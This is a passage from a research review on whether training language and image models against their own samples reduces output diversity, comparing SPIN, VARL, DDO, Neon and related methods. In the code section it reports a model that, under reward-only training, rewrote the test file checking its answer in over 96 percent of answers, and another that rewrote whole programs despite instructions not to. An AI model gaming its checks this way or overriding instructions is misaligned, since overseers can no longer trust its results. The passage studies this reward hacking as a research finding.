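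Qwen3-4B's average across the four scores is 63.2 before training, 64.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, 64.8 after SPIN and 66.7 after the chi-squared method. SPIN is also within 0.2 points of ordinary fine-tuning on the other two models, so its negatives added almost nothing to accuracy in this comparison. The chi-squared method scored 0.7 to 1.8 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

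#### Changing the divergence during training

Liao and colleagues argue that no single divergence suits every stage of training. Their method, IRIS, adjusts the order $a$ of the Rényi divergence from round to round. After four rounds, its average score over ten benchmarks was 44.57. IRIS used 26,000 reference answers and beat ordinary fine-tuning that used 200,000.

One of their two ways of choosing the order is

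$$a_t = 1 + c\,\hat{D}_t,$$

where $\hat{D}_t$ is the estimated gap between the average rewards of the reference answers and the model's own, and $c$ is a positive constant. As long as the gap is positive, the order stays above 1, so this schedule never reaches the orders below 1 that would help to rescue a fading style.

### What the experiments measured

| Source | Models trained | Measures | Average accuracy |
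|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | six benchmarks, MT-Bench, four further reasoning tests | 58.14 → 63.16 (SPIN) |
| Alami and colleagues | Gemma-2B | six benchmarks, MT-Bench | 46.65 → 47.60 (two past opponents, first to third round) |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B | ten benchmarks, implicit rewards | 48.42 → 52.43 (SPACE, Mistral-7B) |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B | ten benchmarks, rewards, log-probabilities | 38.56 → 43.47 (T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B) |
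| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-14B | four benchmarks, rewards, gradient sizes | 63.2 → 66.7 (chi-squared, Qwen3-4B) |
| Liao and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, Qwen2.5-3B | ten benchmarks | 44.57 at the end (IRIS) |

The averages in different rows aren't comparable because the groups used different sets of benchmarks. The first four papers don't report entropy, answer lengths or any measure of variety across samples, nor do Li and colleagues in their main results. Liao and colleagues base their argument on benchmark accuracy. Chen and colleagues come closest to reporting length when they remark that answers from later rounds are typically more concise.

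Accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't measure diversity. Most of them offer a fixed set of options and record which one the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't write anything. GSM8K and IFEval do require writing, but a typical test checks only one answer per question. A model that gave the same correct answer to a question, word for word, every time would score as well as one that gave many different correct answers.

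Small differences in these tables are weak evidence, even about accuracy. The two versions that Alami and colleagues compared had identical settings in the first round, because the original model was the only past opponent available, yet their GSM8K scores differed by 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* both ran SPIN on Zephyr-7B for five rounds, starting from the same IFEval score of 2.76, and ended at 11.75 and 22.88. That gap of about 11 points on one of ten benchmarks changes the average by about 1.1, more than the late decline either paper reports for SPIN on that model. The decline may still be real, since it appears in several runs, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the curves.

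### An indirect clue about entropy

One measurement in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* bears on variety, though the paper uses it for another purpose. It tracks the average log-probability that the model gives to reference answers and to its own samples. For fresh samples from a model $p$, this average is exactly the negative of the model's entropy $H$. For reference answers it is the negative of the fine-tuning loss $L$. Subtracting the average for the model's own samples from the average for the reference answers gives

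$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log p(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(y)] = H-L.$$

The model's entropy minus its loss is zero when the model matches the reference distribution. In the reference set of letters, 90 percent are formal and 10 percent are casual. A model that writes 30 percent casual letters has an entropy of 0.61 and a loss of 0.44, so the difference is positive. A model that writes 2 percent casual letters has an entropy of 0.10 and a loss of 0.41, so the difference is negative.

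In the first round of SPIN, the model assigned higher probability to the reference answers than to its own, but in the second and third rounds this reversed. A model that had narrowed would show this pattern.

Other changes would also produce the reversal. The loss on reference answers may have risen, as the falling rewards in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggest, and that would make the difference negative even if entropy stayed the same. Chen and colleagues also noticed that SPIN's answers became shorter, and shorter answers have higher total log-probabilities because they contain fewer tokens. Sampling at a low temperature would bias the estimate further. The reversal is therefore a reason to measure SPIN's variety properly, but it isn't evidence of how much variety was lost.

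*Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that in nearly half of SPIN's pairs, the reference answer had a higher reward than the model's own answer but a lower log-probability. The paper treats this reversal as a fault in itself. But if the model matched the reference distribution exactly, the reference answer would still be the less probable of the two in about half of all pairs, by chance.

T-SPIN kept the reference answers more probable than the model's own in every round, which points towards a more spread-out model. Its loss has the same tendency. Without the small extra term for the original model's answers, and with the paper's default settings, the loss is lowest when

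$$p_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

This follows from the same argument as SPIN's theorem but doesn't appear in the paper. SPIN's formula also multiplies by $p_t(y)$, which keeps the new model close to the old one. Without that factor, a model that already matched the reference distribution would have a ratio of 1 for every text, and the ideal next model would give every possible text the same probability, including gibberish. Benchmark scores rose, so training stopped well short of that point. T-SPIN might preserve more variety than SPIN, but the loss alone wouldn't ensure that the extra answers were good.

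### Shaping an assistant's character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) use self-generated negatives for a different purpose, to give an assistant a stable personality. They start from a written description of a character, such as a humorous or a deeply caring one. A teacher model answers prompts with this description in its context, and the student model answers the same prompts without it. They then train the student with DPO, using the teacher's answers as chosen and the student's as rejected. In a later stage, they use the student's outputs as positive examples, training it on its own writing about its character and on conversations with itself.

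Treating all of the student's answers as negatives makes more sense here than in SPIN. If the aim is a humorous assistant, the student's ordinary answers lack the intended humour even when they are accurate. But the negative label also applies to every other difference between the two models, so if the teacher writes longer answers or prefers certain phrases, the student learns those habits too. Several students trained by the same teacher could also become more alike, which would reduce diversity across models even if each student's answers remained varied.

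Maiya and colleagues trained three open models on 11 characters. The trained characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters created with a system prompt or by steering the model's internal activations. The training had little or no effect on scores on common capability benchmarks. The comparisons with prompting and steering don't isolate the effect of the negatives, because neither alternative involves fine-tuning and the full method includes the later stage.

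Tests of how robustly a model keeps its character don't measure variety. A humorous assistant would score the same whether it told a different joke each time or repeated the same one. Some narrowing is intended, because a developer who wants a consistent character wants fewer answers that depart from it. Narrowing would be harmful if it reduced variety among the answers that fit the character.

### Preference training in general

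Outside self-play, researchers have directly measured how much the answers of preference-trained models vary. In most of this training, a person or a reward model ranks the answers, so the results apply to self-generated negatives only by analogy.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can give several different answers to prompts that allow many. It samples repeatedly from the model, groups answers that a user would regard as equivalent, and counts the groups. Across 20 leading models, the answers were much less varied than those of human writers, and larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. This suggests that current training leaves models with a narrow range. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the gap between finished models and people could also come from earlier training stages.

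Shypula and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They compare preference-trained models with base and ordinarily fine-tuned models, counting only distinct outputs that meet a quality threshold. The preference-trained models used a narrower range of words and sentence structures but produced more distinct valid outputs. This was because a larger share of their outputs were valid, not because the valid outputs were more varied.

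An invented example shows how both findings can hold for the same pair of models. Before training, 30 percent of a model's answers are valid, and these are spread evenly over 100 approaches. After training, 90 percent are valid, but they cover only 20 approaches. No two invalid answers are the same. The table gives the expected number of distinct answers.

| Samples | All distinct answers: before | After | Distinct valid answers: before | After |
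|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 96 | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 795 | 120 | 95 | 20 |

With ten samples, the trained model gives fewer distinct answers than the original but more than twice as many distinct valid ones, so it is better for a user who wants a few usable ideas. With a hundred samples, the original model gives more of both, because the trained model has lost eighty of the original hundred approaches and has already used almost all of those it has left. A test that counted valid answers in only ten samples would record an improvement and miss this loss.

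Zhu and colleagues found a similar reversal in their mathematics experiments, where training on correct answers alone improved accuracy on the first attempt but reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts. The number of samples therefore matters as much as the definition of a distinct answer. Detecting the loss of a minority style requires large samples, because a style that accounts for one answer in a hundred will usually be missing from ten samples whether or not training has removed it.

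The same reasoning may apply to SPIN, which raised the model's GSM8K score from 26.76 to 38.97 percent, a factor of 1.46. If the share of correct samples rose by the same factor, the variety among correct solutions could fall by almost a third and a small batch of samples would still contain as many distinct correct solutions as before. SPIN may therefore have narrowed the model's distribution while giving users more distinct correct solutions, but the benchmark results are equally compatible with no narrowing.

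## Can a discriminator trained on human text restore variety?

The self-play experiments did not measure variety, but Damani and colleagues did, in a model trained to write stories. Training only on a judge's verdicts made the stories more uniform. Adding a discriminator trained on human stories to the reward kept the mix of tones and genres close to the human one, and the model improved almost as much. Because all of the discriminator's negatives were the model's own stories, this is the strongest evidence that labeling all of a model's outputs as negatives can preserve variety. However, earlier attempts to train text generators against a discriminator mostly reduced variety, and the new result depends on several design choices besides the labels.

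### How VARL works

Verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL) trains two copies of one language model together. The generator answers prompts, and the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a person wrote a given answer.

1. The generator writes eight answers to each of 128 prompts.
2. A checker passes or fails each answer. For code it runs unit tests. For stories, another language model decides whether the answer is better than a human story written for the same prompt.
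3. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns the reward
$$R = c\cdot D(\phi(y),x),$$
where $c$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and $\phi(y)$ is the part or description of the answer that the discriminator sees.
4. The discriminator trains on human answers labelled 1 and on the generator's passing answers labelled 0.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

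The reward is a product, so an answer that fails the check gets zero reward even if it is human-like, and an answer that passes gets a low reward if it is easy to recognise as the model's.

### How overuse lowers the reward

Suppose that 10 percent of human stories and 50 percent of the model's passing stories are ominous, and that an ideal discriminator uses only tone to tell them apart. It gives an ominous story a score of 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and any other story a score of 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. Without the discriminator, both would score 1. The model therefore learns to write fewer ominous stories. The pressure stops when 10 percent of its passing stories are ominous, because both kinds then score 0.5.

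The judge's taste has the opposite effect. If ominous stories passed twice as often as others, reward-only training would eventually make every story ominous. Under VARL, the two rewards balance when ominous stories make up 15 percent of all the model's stories and 26 percent of those that pass. So VARL limits how much the model exaggerates the judge's preferences but doesn't stop it from doing so.

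A style can still disappear, because $D$ never exceeds 1. If a style accounts for 10 percent of human stories and the model has almost stopped using it, that style scores close to 1 and everything else scores about 0.47. If the judge passes the rare style less than 47 percent as often as the rest, its expected reward is lower and it disappears. Damani and colleagues considered the formula $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$, which grows without limit as a feature becomes rarer in the model's output relative to human text. They chose plain $D$ because bounded rewards make training less noisy. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice in control tasks, where some formulas only reward what the learner does too rarely and others only punish what it does too often.

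With an ideal discriminator, the expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by

$$\frac12-\frac14\sum_z\frac{(\rho(z)-\pi(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)},$$

where $\rho(z)$ and $\pi(z)$ are the shares of feature $z$ among human answers and among the model's passing answers. The sum is zero only when the two mixes match. Apart from rescaling, $D$ is the capped reward that Li and colleagues derived for their chi-squared version of self-play, so it has the same weakness with styles that are almost lost.

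### The story experiment

Damani and colleagues used highly rated human stories from a collection of Reddit writing prompts, with 25,000 prompts for training and 200 for testing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the stories, then trained copies of the fine-tuned model in different ways. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was the judge during training. For the final evaluation they used GPT-5.5 and a different judging prompt, so that a model couldn't score well just by fitting the first judge's scoring.

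GPT-5.5 labeled 200 stories from each model on 15 features, including genre, tone, tense, pacing and type of ending. The two measures of variety are the entropy of the labels and their distance from the human mix, each averaged over the features. The distance is the smallest share of stories whose label would have to change to match the human mix.

VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent. Reward-only training did marginally better on win rate, but its stories were substantially less varied than VARL's. It had the lowest entropy of all the methods and ended up furthest from the human mix. More than half of its stories were ominous, compared with 10 percent of the human ones. GPT-5.5 also labelled 30 percent of the reward-only stories as overwritten, a label it gave to almost no stories from the other methods.

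Developers usually try to prevent this kind of drift with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. Damani and colleagues tested reward-only training with no penalty and with two penalty strengths. The stronger penalty kept the stories somewhat more human-like but limited the win rate, and the stories were still further from the human mix than VARL's. Their explanation is that the penalty applies to each token, whereas tone is a property of the whole story. An ominous story can consist of words to which the original model also gave high probability.

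The variety scores treat each feature separately, so a model that wrote all its horror in the first person and all its comedy in the third could score as well as one that combined them freely. Some features, such as coherence, measure quality, and a model can raise its entropy on these by writing more bad stories, though the distance to the human mix guards against that. The 200 stories presumably answer the 200 test prompts, so the scores are weak evidence of how much the stories would differ if one user repeated a request.

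### Code, and a warning about rare behaviour

On a bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent while keeping edits about as small as human programmers'. With reward-only training, the model reached a similar accuracy by rewriting whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to.

A third task shows how the pressure against overuse develops during training. The model had to combine numbers to reach a target, but it could cheat by rewriting the test file that checked its answer. Under reward-only training, the model cheated in more than 96 percent of answers, with or without a KL penalty. Under VARL, cheating began to spread around step 30, then fell to about 1 percent, while true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work.

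But 10 percent of the reference answers in this task also cheated. An ideal discriminator would score cheating above 0.5 whenever it made up less than 10 percent of the model's passing answers, and cheating always passes the check. Cheating should therefore have settled at 10 percent of passing answers or higher, but VARL nearly eliminated it. A legitimate style with a 10 percent share might vanish in the same way. However, the model's cheats may have looked different from those in the reference set, in which case the discriminator could have rejected the model's cheats while accepting the reference ones.

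### Why earlier text generators narrowed

Researchers began training text generators against discriminators in 2017, and many reported better sentences. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed that much of this improvement came with a loss of variety. Lowering the sampling temperature can make any language model write safer sentences, so they compared models across a range of temperatures. On real news text, ordinary maximum likelihood training gave a better combination of quality and variety than any text GAN they tested.

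The table gives some of their results on news sentences. BLEU-5 measures how much the generated sentences overlap with real news, using word sequences up to five words long. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much the generated sentences overlap with each other, so a lower score means more variety.

| Source of sentences | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
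| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

TextGAN wrote nearly the same sentence over and over. LeakGAN scored higher than the real data on BLEU-5, but maximum likelihood did better than LeakGAN on both measures. Caccia and colleagues also built their own text GAN, tuned it over 300 trials, and saw entropy drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Their best versions had low learning rates and long ordinary pretraining, so they stayed close to the maximum-likelihood solution.

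Progress after that was slow. *InitialGAN* (2022) reports the first text GAN to beat maximum likelihood without any pretraining. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) got adversarial imitation to work on T5 models, but only when they started from a checkpoint already trained by maximum likelihood. They found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. Their clearest gains in variety came from a different method that learns from the reference answers alone, without samples from the model.

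VARL begins with a far more capable generator and discriminator than the early text GANs had, which probably explains part of the difference. Damani and colleagues compared it with reward-only training only at a temperature of 0.8. A higher temperature would make the reward-only stories more varied but somewhat worse. It would be a poor remedy for a model whose stories are ominous half the time, because it makes every word choice more random, not just the choice of tone. Still, only a temperature sweep could show how much of VARL's advantage remains.

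### How much comes from the training recipe

#### What the discriminator sees

In the story experiment, the discriminator compared notes that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had written about each story. The notes covered plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, with at most three sentences on each. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full text, it relied heavily on length. The generator's stories then swung between long and short, and the judge's reward stayed lower than with the notes.

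The notes therefore determine which kinds of variety the training can protect. They cover tone, wordiness and imagery, but the instructions to Gemini don't include vocabulary, dialect or sentence rhythm. If the model's writing became less varied in those respects, the discriminator would have little information with which to detect it. The 15 features in the evaluation overlap with the notes, so the evaluation would probably miss the loss as well.

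#### Keeping the discriminator up to date

If a discriminator stops learning, the model trained against it can soon learn to exploit it. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student is rewarded for high scores. When the discriminator was frozen, the student found a loophole after about 300 steps and began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

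*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) found the same loophole with a discriminator that uses only eight readable features. After the policy learned to exploit length, the frozen discriminator ranked a human demonstration above the policy's answer only about 8 percent of the time. Retraining the discriminator during the run raised the policy's win rate against a standard instruct model from 58.1 to 85.8 percent.

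#### Which samples count as negatives

VARL uses only answers that pass the checker as negatives. If wrong answers were included, the discriminator could separate the two groups by their mistakes and learn nothing about style. With this filter, every negative is a false negative by the checker's standard, so labelling good answers as bad should do the most damage here, yet VARL still maintained variety.

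Half of the negatives come from recent samples and half from a random selection of all passing samples so far. Replaying older samples keeps the discriminator from forgetting old faults, but it can also prolong a correction after a fault has fallen to the human level. If the share of ominous stories has already fallen to the human level of 10 percent, but 30 percent of the replayed stories are ominous, then 20 percent of all the negatives are ominous. The discriminator then scores ominous stories at 0.33 and others at 0.53, so the share keeps falling. Replayed cheats may have helped push cheating below its reference share in the same way.

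Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give an example in which replay has the opposite effect. A teacher gives one of two kinds of answer 80 percent of the time, and a student that recently gave it half the time has just dropped to 20 percent. With only fresh negatives, the log rewards of the two kinds of answer differ by 2.77. Replaying half of the negatives reduces this to 2.01, so the model reacts less to a temporary swing. In their GAD-style experiments, replay cut the number of times the discriminator fell below chance from six to one and raised scores by one to two points.

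#### What happens without these choices

VARL also skips updating the discriminator whenever it already classifies more than 80 percent of the latest batch correctly. The published ablations cover the KL penalty, the discriminator's input and the multiplication of the two rewards, but not this threshold or the replay. Results from related methods suggest that these details can determine whether the training works.

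*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced RARO, in which one language model serves as both writer and critic. The critic compares an expert's answer with the model's and reasons about which is the expert's, or declares a tie. On mathematics problems, a small RARO model reached 41.3 percent accuracy, against 35.7 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Without replay it reached 35.4 percent, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, and without the tie option it reached 38.6 percent. In GAD, leaving out the discriminator's warm-up lowered a score from 50.8 to 49.0, just under the 49.2 of ordinary fine-tuning. These scores measure quality, so they don't show how the omissions affected variety.

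### How much comes from the negative labels

Damani and colleagues also trained a story model on the discriminator's reward alone. Without a checker to filter them, all the model's stories, good and bad, served as negatives. This model stayed close to the human mix, but its win rate improved only marginally. On the bug-fixing task, the same kind of training kept edits small but didn't improve accuracy. These results seem to show that the comparison with human text preserved variety and the checker improved quality.

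There is also a hint of actual recovery. Fine-tuning on human stories had moved the model further from the human mix, because its stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops. The discriminator-only model started from that checkpoint and still ended close to the human mix. But the discriminator read Gemini's notes rather than the stories, so the ablation doesn't show what effect the labels would have on raw text.

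How training uses the labels may matter more than the labels themselves. Cai and colleagues compared RARO with three rounds of DPO that always treated the expert's answer as chosen and the model's own as rejected, which is close to SPIN. The mathematics columns in the table show accuracy, and the poetry columns show the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. The DPO rows show the best of the three rounds.

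| Training | Mathematics, 1.5B / 3B / 7B model | Poetry, 1.5B / 3B / 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.7 / 39.0 / 42.3 | 2.3 / 2.3 / 5.9 |
| DPO, own answer always rejected | 33.0 / 34.2 / 36.9 | 0.0 / 6.6 / 5.1 |
| RARO | 41.3 / 49.1 / 57.5 | 7.8 / 17.2 / 25.0 |

DPO made the models worse at mathematics at every size, while RARO improved them, even though both methods treat the expert's answer as the better one. DPO uses a negative label to directly lower the probability of one particular answer, whereas RARO uses it to train a critic. The model then learns from the critic's judgments of its new answers, some of which are in its favor. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because RARO's models also learn to reason before answering, while the expert answers used in DPO contain no reasoning. The main comparisons don't measure variety, so a RARO model could write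 better poems that are also more alike.

The only experiment that directly examines variety in GAD suggests that the method reduces it. Ye and colleagues set up a toy teacher whose answers fall into several clusters, and a student that can represent only one. Ordinary fine-tuning stretched the student across all the clusters, whereas GAD concentrated it on those it could reach. Ye and colleagues regard this as an advantage for a small student. A large language model can represent many styles at once, so the toy result may not carry over to VARL, but it is a reason not to assume that every discriminator increases variety.

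Developers can also reward variety directly, without negative labels. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards a model for differences in genre, tone, style and the names it uses. It also tests a penalty for stories with unusually many or few names, since a model could otherwise exploit the reward for varied names. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards variety only when an answer meets a quality threshold set by the original model's performance on the same prompt, much as VARL's checker gates the discriminator. Rewards like these encourage any difference between stories, whereas a discriminator favours the differences found in human writing. Damani and colleagues did not compare VARL with either kind of reward, so a direct reward might preserve as much variety without labelling good stories as worse.

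## What does the evidence from image models show?

Using image generators' own samples as negatives in training has repeatedly improved their FID, a score that reflects both quality and diversity. The few studies that measured diversity separately found mostly small changes, some up and some down. The direction of the change seems to depend on how the negatives differ from the images the model should produce.

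### Why GANs lose modes

An ideal GAN would reproduce the whole data distribution, but trained GANs often produce only some of the kinds of image in their data. Suppose a dataset has four equally common kinds of image, and the generator makes the first kind 40 percent of the time and each of the others 20 percent. An ideal discriminator then gives images of the first kind a 0.38 probability of being real and the others a probability of 0.56.

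The generator's reward is an average over its own samples, so while the discriminator stays fixed, the generator maximizes its reward by making only one of the three higher-scoring kinds and none of the other three kinds. An updated discriminator would score that one kind at 0.2 and the missing kinds at 1, so the generator would switch to one of the missing kinds.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reproduces an experiment on data that formed eight clusters arranged in a ring. The generator produced only one cluster at a time, moving to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject it. A modified generator, whose gradient took the discriminator's next few updates into account, learned all eight. Both versions labelled every generated point as fake, so the labels alone can't explain why the first generator missed clusters.

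A GAN's generator never trains directly on the real data, whereas the model in self-play fine-tuning does, so mode collapse in GANs is weak evidence against self-play. It is more relevant to methods such as VARL, where a generator also learns only from a discriminator's scores.

### Fine-tuning finished generators

In each round of Zheng and colleagues' direct discriminative optimization (DDO), the frozen diffusion model generates 50,000 images as negatives, and the original training images serve as the reference set.

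| Dataset | FID before | FID after | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with class labels | 1.85 | 1.30 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, without class labels | 1.97 | 1.38 | 12 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 pixels | 1.60 | 0.97 | 24 |
| ImageNet, 512×512 pixels | 1.96 | 1.26 | 28 |

About half of the gain on CIFAR-10 with class labels came in the first round, which lowered FID to 1.58. Continuing the original maximum-likelihood training on the same real images didn't help and sometimes made FID worse, so the negatives must have contributed something the real images alone did not.

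Zheng and colleagues also selected models for low FID. In each round, they tried about 20 combinations of settings. On CIFAR-10 they measured FID 30 times during each run, so the model that entered the next round had the lowest FID of roughly 600 candidates. If FID doesn't detect a kind of narrowing, this selection would not prevent it.

The DDO paper's own explanation is that the method concentrates a model on its main modes, which implies some narrowing. The paper's experiments with VAR, a model that generates images as sequences of discrete tokens, fit this explanation. The smaller VAR model had an FID of 11.33 when it sampled from its full distribution, and two short rounds of DDO reduced this to 3.12. Forbidding the model to choose unlikely tokens reduced it to 3.62 without further training. This restriction can only narrow the distribution at each step, yet it achieved 94 percent of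 DDO's improvement. DDO may have made a similar change, though different changes to a distribution can produce similar scores.

### What FID can miss

To compute FID, researchers pass real and generated images through an image classifier and record its internal features. They then compare the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in the two sets:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

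The subscripts $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Suppose that a rare kind of picture makes up 1 percent of the data and lies three standard deviations from the rest on one feature. One model produces every kind in the right proportion, but the spread of its images is 10 percent too wide, which gives it an FID of 0.011. A second model never produces the rare kind but reproduces everything else perfectly, and it has a lower (better) FID of 0.003. Training that turned the first model into the second would therefore improve FID while eliminating the rare kind.

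If the missing kind made up 10 percent of the data, the second model's FID would be 0.21, about 75 times as high. So a very low FID is good evidence that a model hasn't lost a common kind of image, as long as the classifier's features can distinguish that kind, but it is weak evidence about rare kinds.

In the ImageNet tests, FID also couldn't reveal a change in how often each class appeared. These models receive the class as an input, and Zheng and colleagues generated equal numbers of images from every class because they found this balance crucial for FID. A model could still lose variety within a class, for example by no longer generating unusual poses of one breed of dog. A model could drop a whole class only in the CIFAR-10 test without labels. Each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of that dataset, so the low final FID makes it unlikely that any class disappeared completely.

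Two other measures, precision and recall, are meant to separate quality from diversity. Each image is given a ball in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside a ball around some real image. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside a ball around some generated image. A model that kept making the same few perfect pictures would have high precision and low recall.

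Recall depends mainly on whether a model produces a kind of image at all, and much less on how often it does. If a kind falls from 10 percent of the output to 1 percent, a sample of 50,000 still contains about 500 examples, and recall may barely change. Zheng and colleagues don't report precision, recall, or results for individual classes. Their experiments show that DDO brings a model closer to the data on average, but don't show what happened to rare images.

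### Moving away from a self-trained copy

Neon, the method of Alemohammad and colleagues, reverses the effect of a brief round of training on the model's own images:

$$\theta_{\text{Neon}}=\theta_r-w(\theta_s-\theta_r).$$

Here $\theta_r$ are the original parameters, $\theta_s$ are those of the self-trained copy, and $w$ sets the length of the reversed step.

Neon can restore a mode that a model under-represents. For example, suppose a model writes 90 percent formal letters and 10 percent casual ones, but its sampler favours likely outputs, so only about 1 percent of the sampled letters are casual. Briefly training a copy of the model on those samples might lower the copy's casual share to 8 percent. If the log-odds between the two styles change in proportion to the parameters, a reversed step with $w=1$ raises the original model's casual share to 12.4 percent, and $w=2$ raises it to 15.4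 percent.

The direction of the step doesn't depend on any reference set, and the developer uses real images only to choose $w$ by measuring FID. The step therefore helps if casual letters should make up 15 percent of the output, but does harm if 10 percent was already right. The theorem behind Neon accounts for this by requiring a suitable relation between the sampler's bias and the model's error. Alemohammad and colleagues argue that samplers favouring likely outputs meet this requirement when the model is already good. But a model that writes 12 percent casual letters when it should write 10 doesn't meet it, however small its error.

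The step often helped. On CIFAR-10 with class labels, 6,000 generated images were enough to lower a diffusion model's FID from 1.78 to 1.38, and the step added 1.75 percent to the original training. On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, FID fell from 2.39 to 1.12. Images from a different type of generator also worked as negatives, though less well. Corrupted real photographs gave no improvement, so moving away from arbitrary bad images isn't enough.

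Alemohammad and colleagues measured precision and recall as they increased $w$. Recall rose, peaked near the setting with the best FID, then fell. Precision fell throughout. On the face photographs, it dropped from about 0.78 with no reversed step to 0.40 at $w=3$, well past the best setting. They attribute the rise in recall to restored modes.

Part of the rise in recall may come from bad outliers. A bad generated image that lies far from all the others has a very large ball around it, which may contain many real images. Recall can therefore rise because a model makes more outliers, and one would expect precision to fall at the same time. The FID gains make it unlikely that outliers account for the whole effect.

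SIMS, an earlier method from 2024, also trains a copy on the model's own images but doesn't merge the parameters. It keeps both models and combines their predictions at every sampling step:

$$(1+\omega)f_{\text{original}}-\omega f_{\text{copy}}.$$

Alemohammad and colleagues list an FID of 1.33 for SIMS on CIFAR-10 without class labels, and 1.38 for both Neon and DDO. SIMS runs two models, so each image takes twice as much computation.

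### Exaggerating the negatives

If a self-trained copy is useful because it exaggerates the model's faults, using training images that exaggerate those faults further might work better. Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs*, tested this on models that turn random noise into an image in a single step.

Small changes in the noise alter the image in many directions, some much more strongly than others. The strengths of these directions are the singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\ldots$ of the matrix of derivatives, with $\sigma_1$ the largest. The method moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the squared strength of the weaker directions into the strongest one:

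$$\tilde\sigma_1^2=\sigma_1^2+\alpha\sum_{k\ge2}\sigma_k^2,\qquad \tilde\sigma_k^2=(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_k^2\quad(k\ge2).$$

The result is a caricature of the original image. Batsell and colleagues chose this change because ordinary self-training also concentrates a model's variation in fewer directions. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on the caricatures and then applied Neon's reversed step. Adding random noise of the same size to the images instead worked less well, so the gain came from the direction of the change.

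They also report coverage, the share of real images whose own ball contains at least one generated image. A few generated outliers can't inflate coverage the way they can inflate recall. Each cell in the table gives results for the original model, then ordinary Neon, then Neon with the modified images, all on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels.

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
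| IMM | 8.34 → 7.32 → 6.25 | .585 → .598 → .615 | .647 → .654 → .647 | .662 → .693 → .714 |
| MeanFlow, small | 6.08 → 5.70 → 5.60 | .717 → .720 → .725 | .452 → .452 → .451 | .749 → .755 → .759 |
| MeanFlow, large | 3.97 → 3.74 → 3.70 | .752 → .764 → .763 | .494 → .486 → .483 | .828 → .837 → .839 |
| AlphaFlow, small | 5.55 → 5.36 → 5.16 | .748 → .743 → .740 | .450 → .454 → .455 | .794 → .791 → .791 |
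| AlphaFlow, large | 2.93 → 2.64 → 2.59 | .695 → .701 → .705 | .596 → .593 → .589 | .811 → .820 → .821 |

FID improved in every row, but only the small AlphaFlow model clearly repeats the earlier Neon pattern of lower precision and higher recall. In the other four models, ordinary Neon raised precision, while recall rose in one, stayed level in one and fell in two. Restoring lost modes therefore can't be the main reason for the better FID in all of these models.

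Batsell and colleagues conclude from the coverage scores that their method improves both quality and diversity. But coverage can rise without any gain in diversity. If a model made the same kinds of picture as before but drew them more realistically, more of them would land close to real images. The safest conclusion is that the reversed step caused no large loss of diversity in these five models. SIMS-style guidance also worked better when the copy trained on the modified images, giving IMM an FID of 6.92, compared with 7.59 when the copy trained on ordinary samples.

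### Adversarial imitation with one image per prompt
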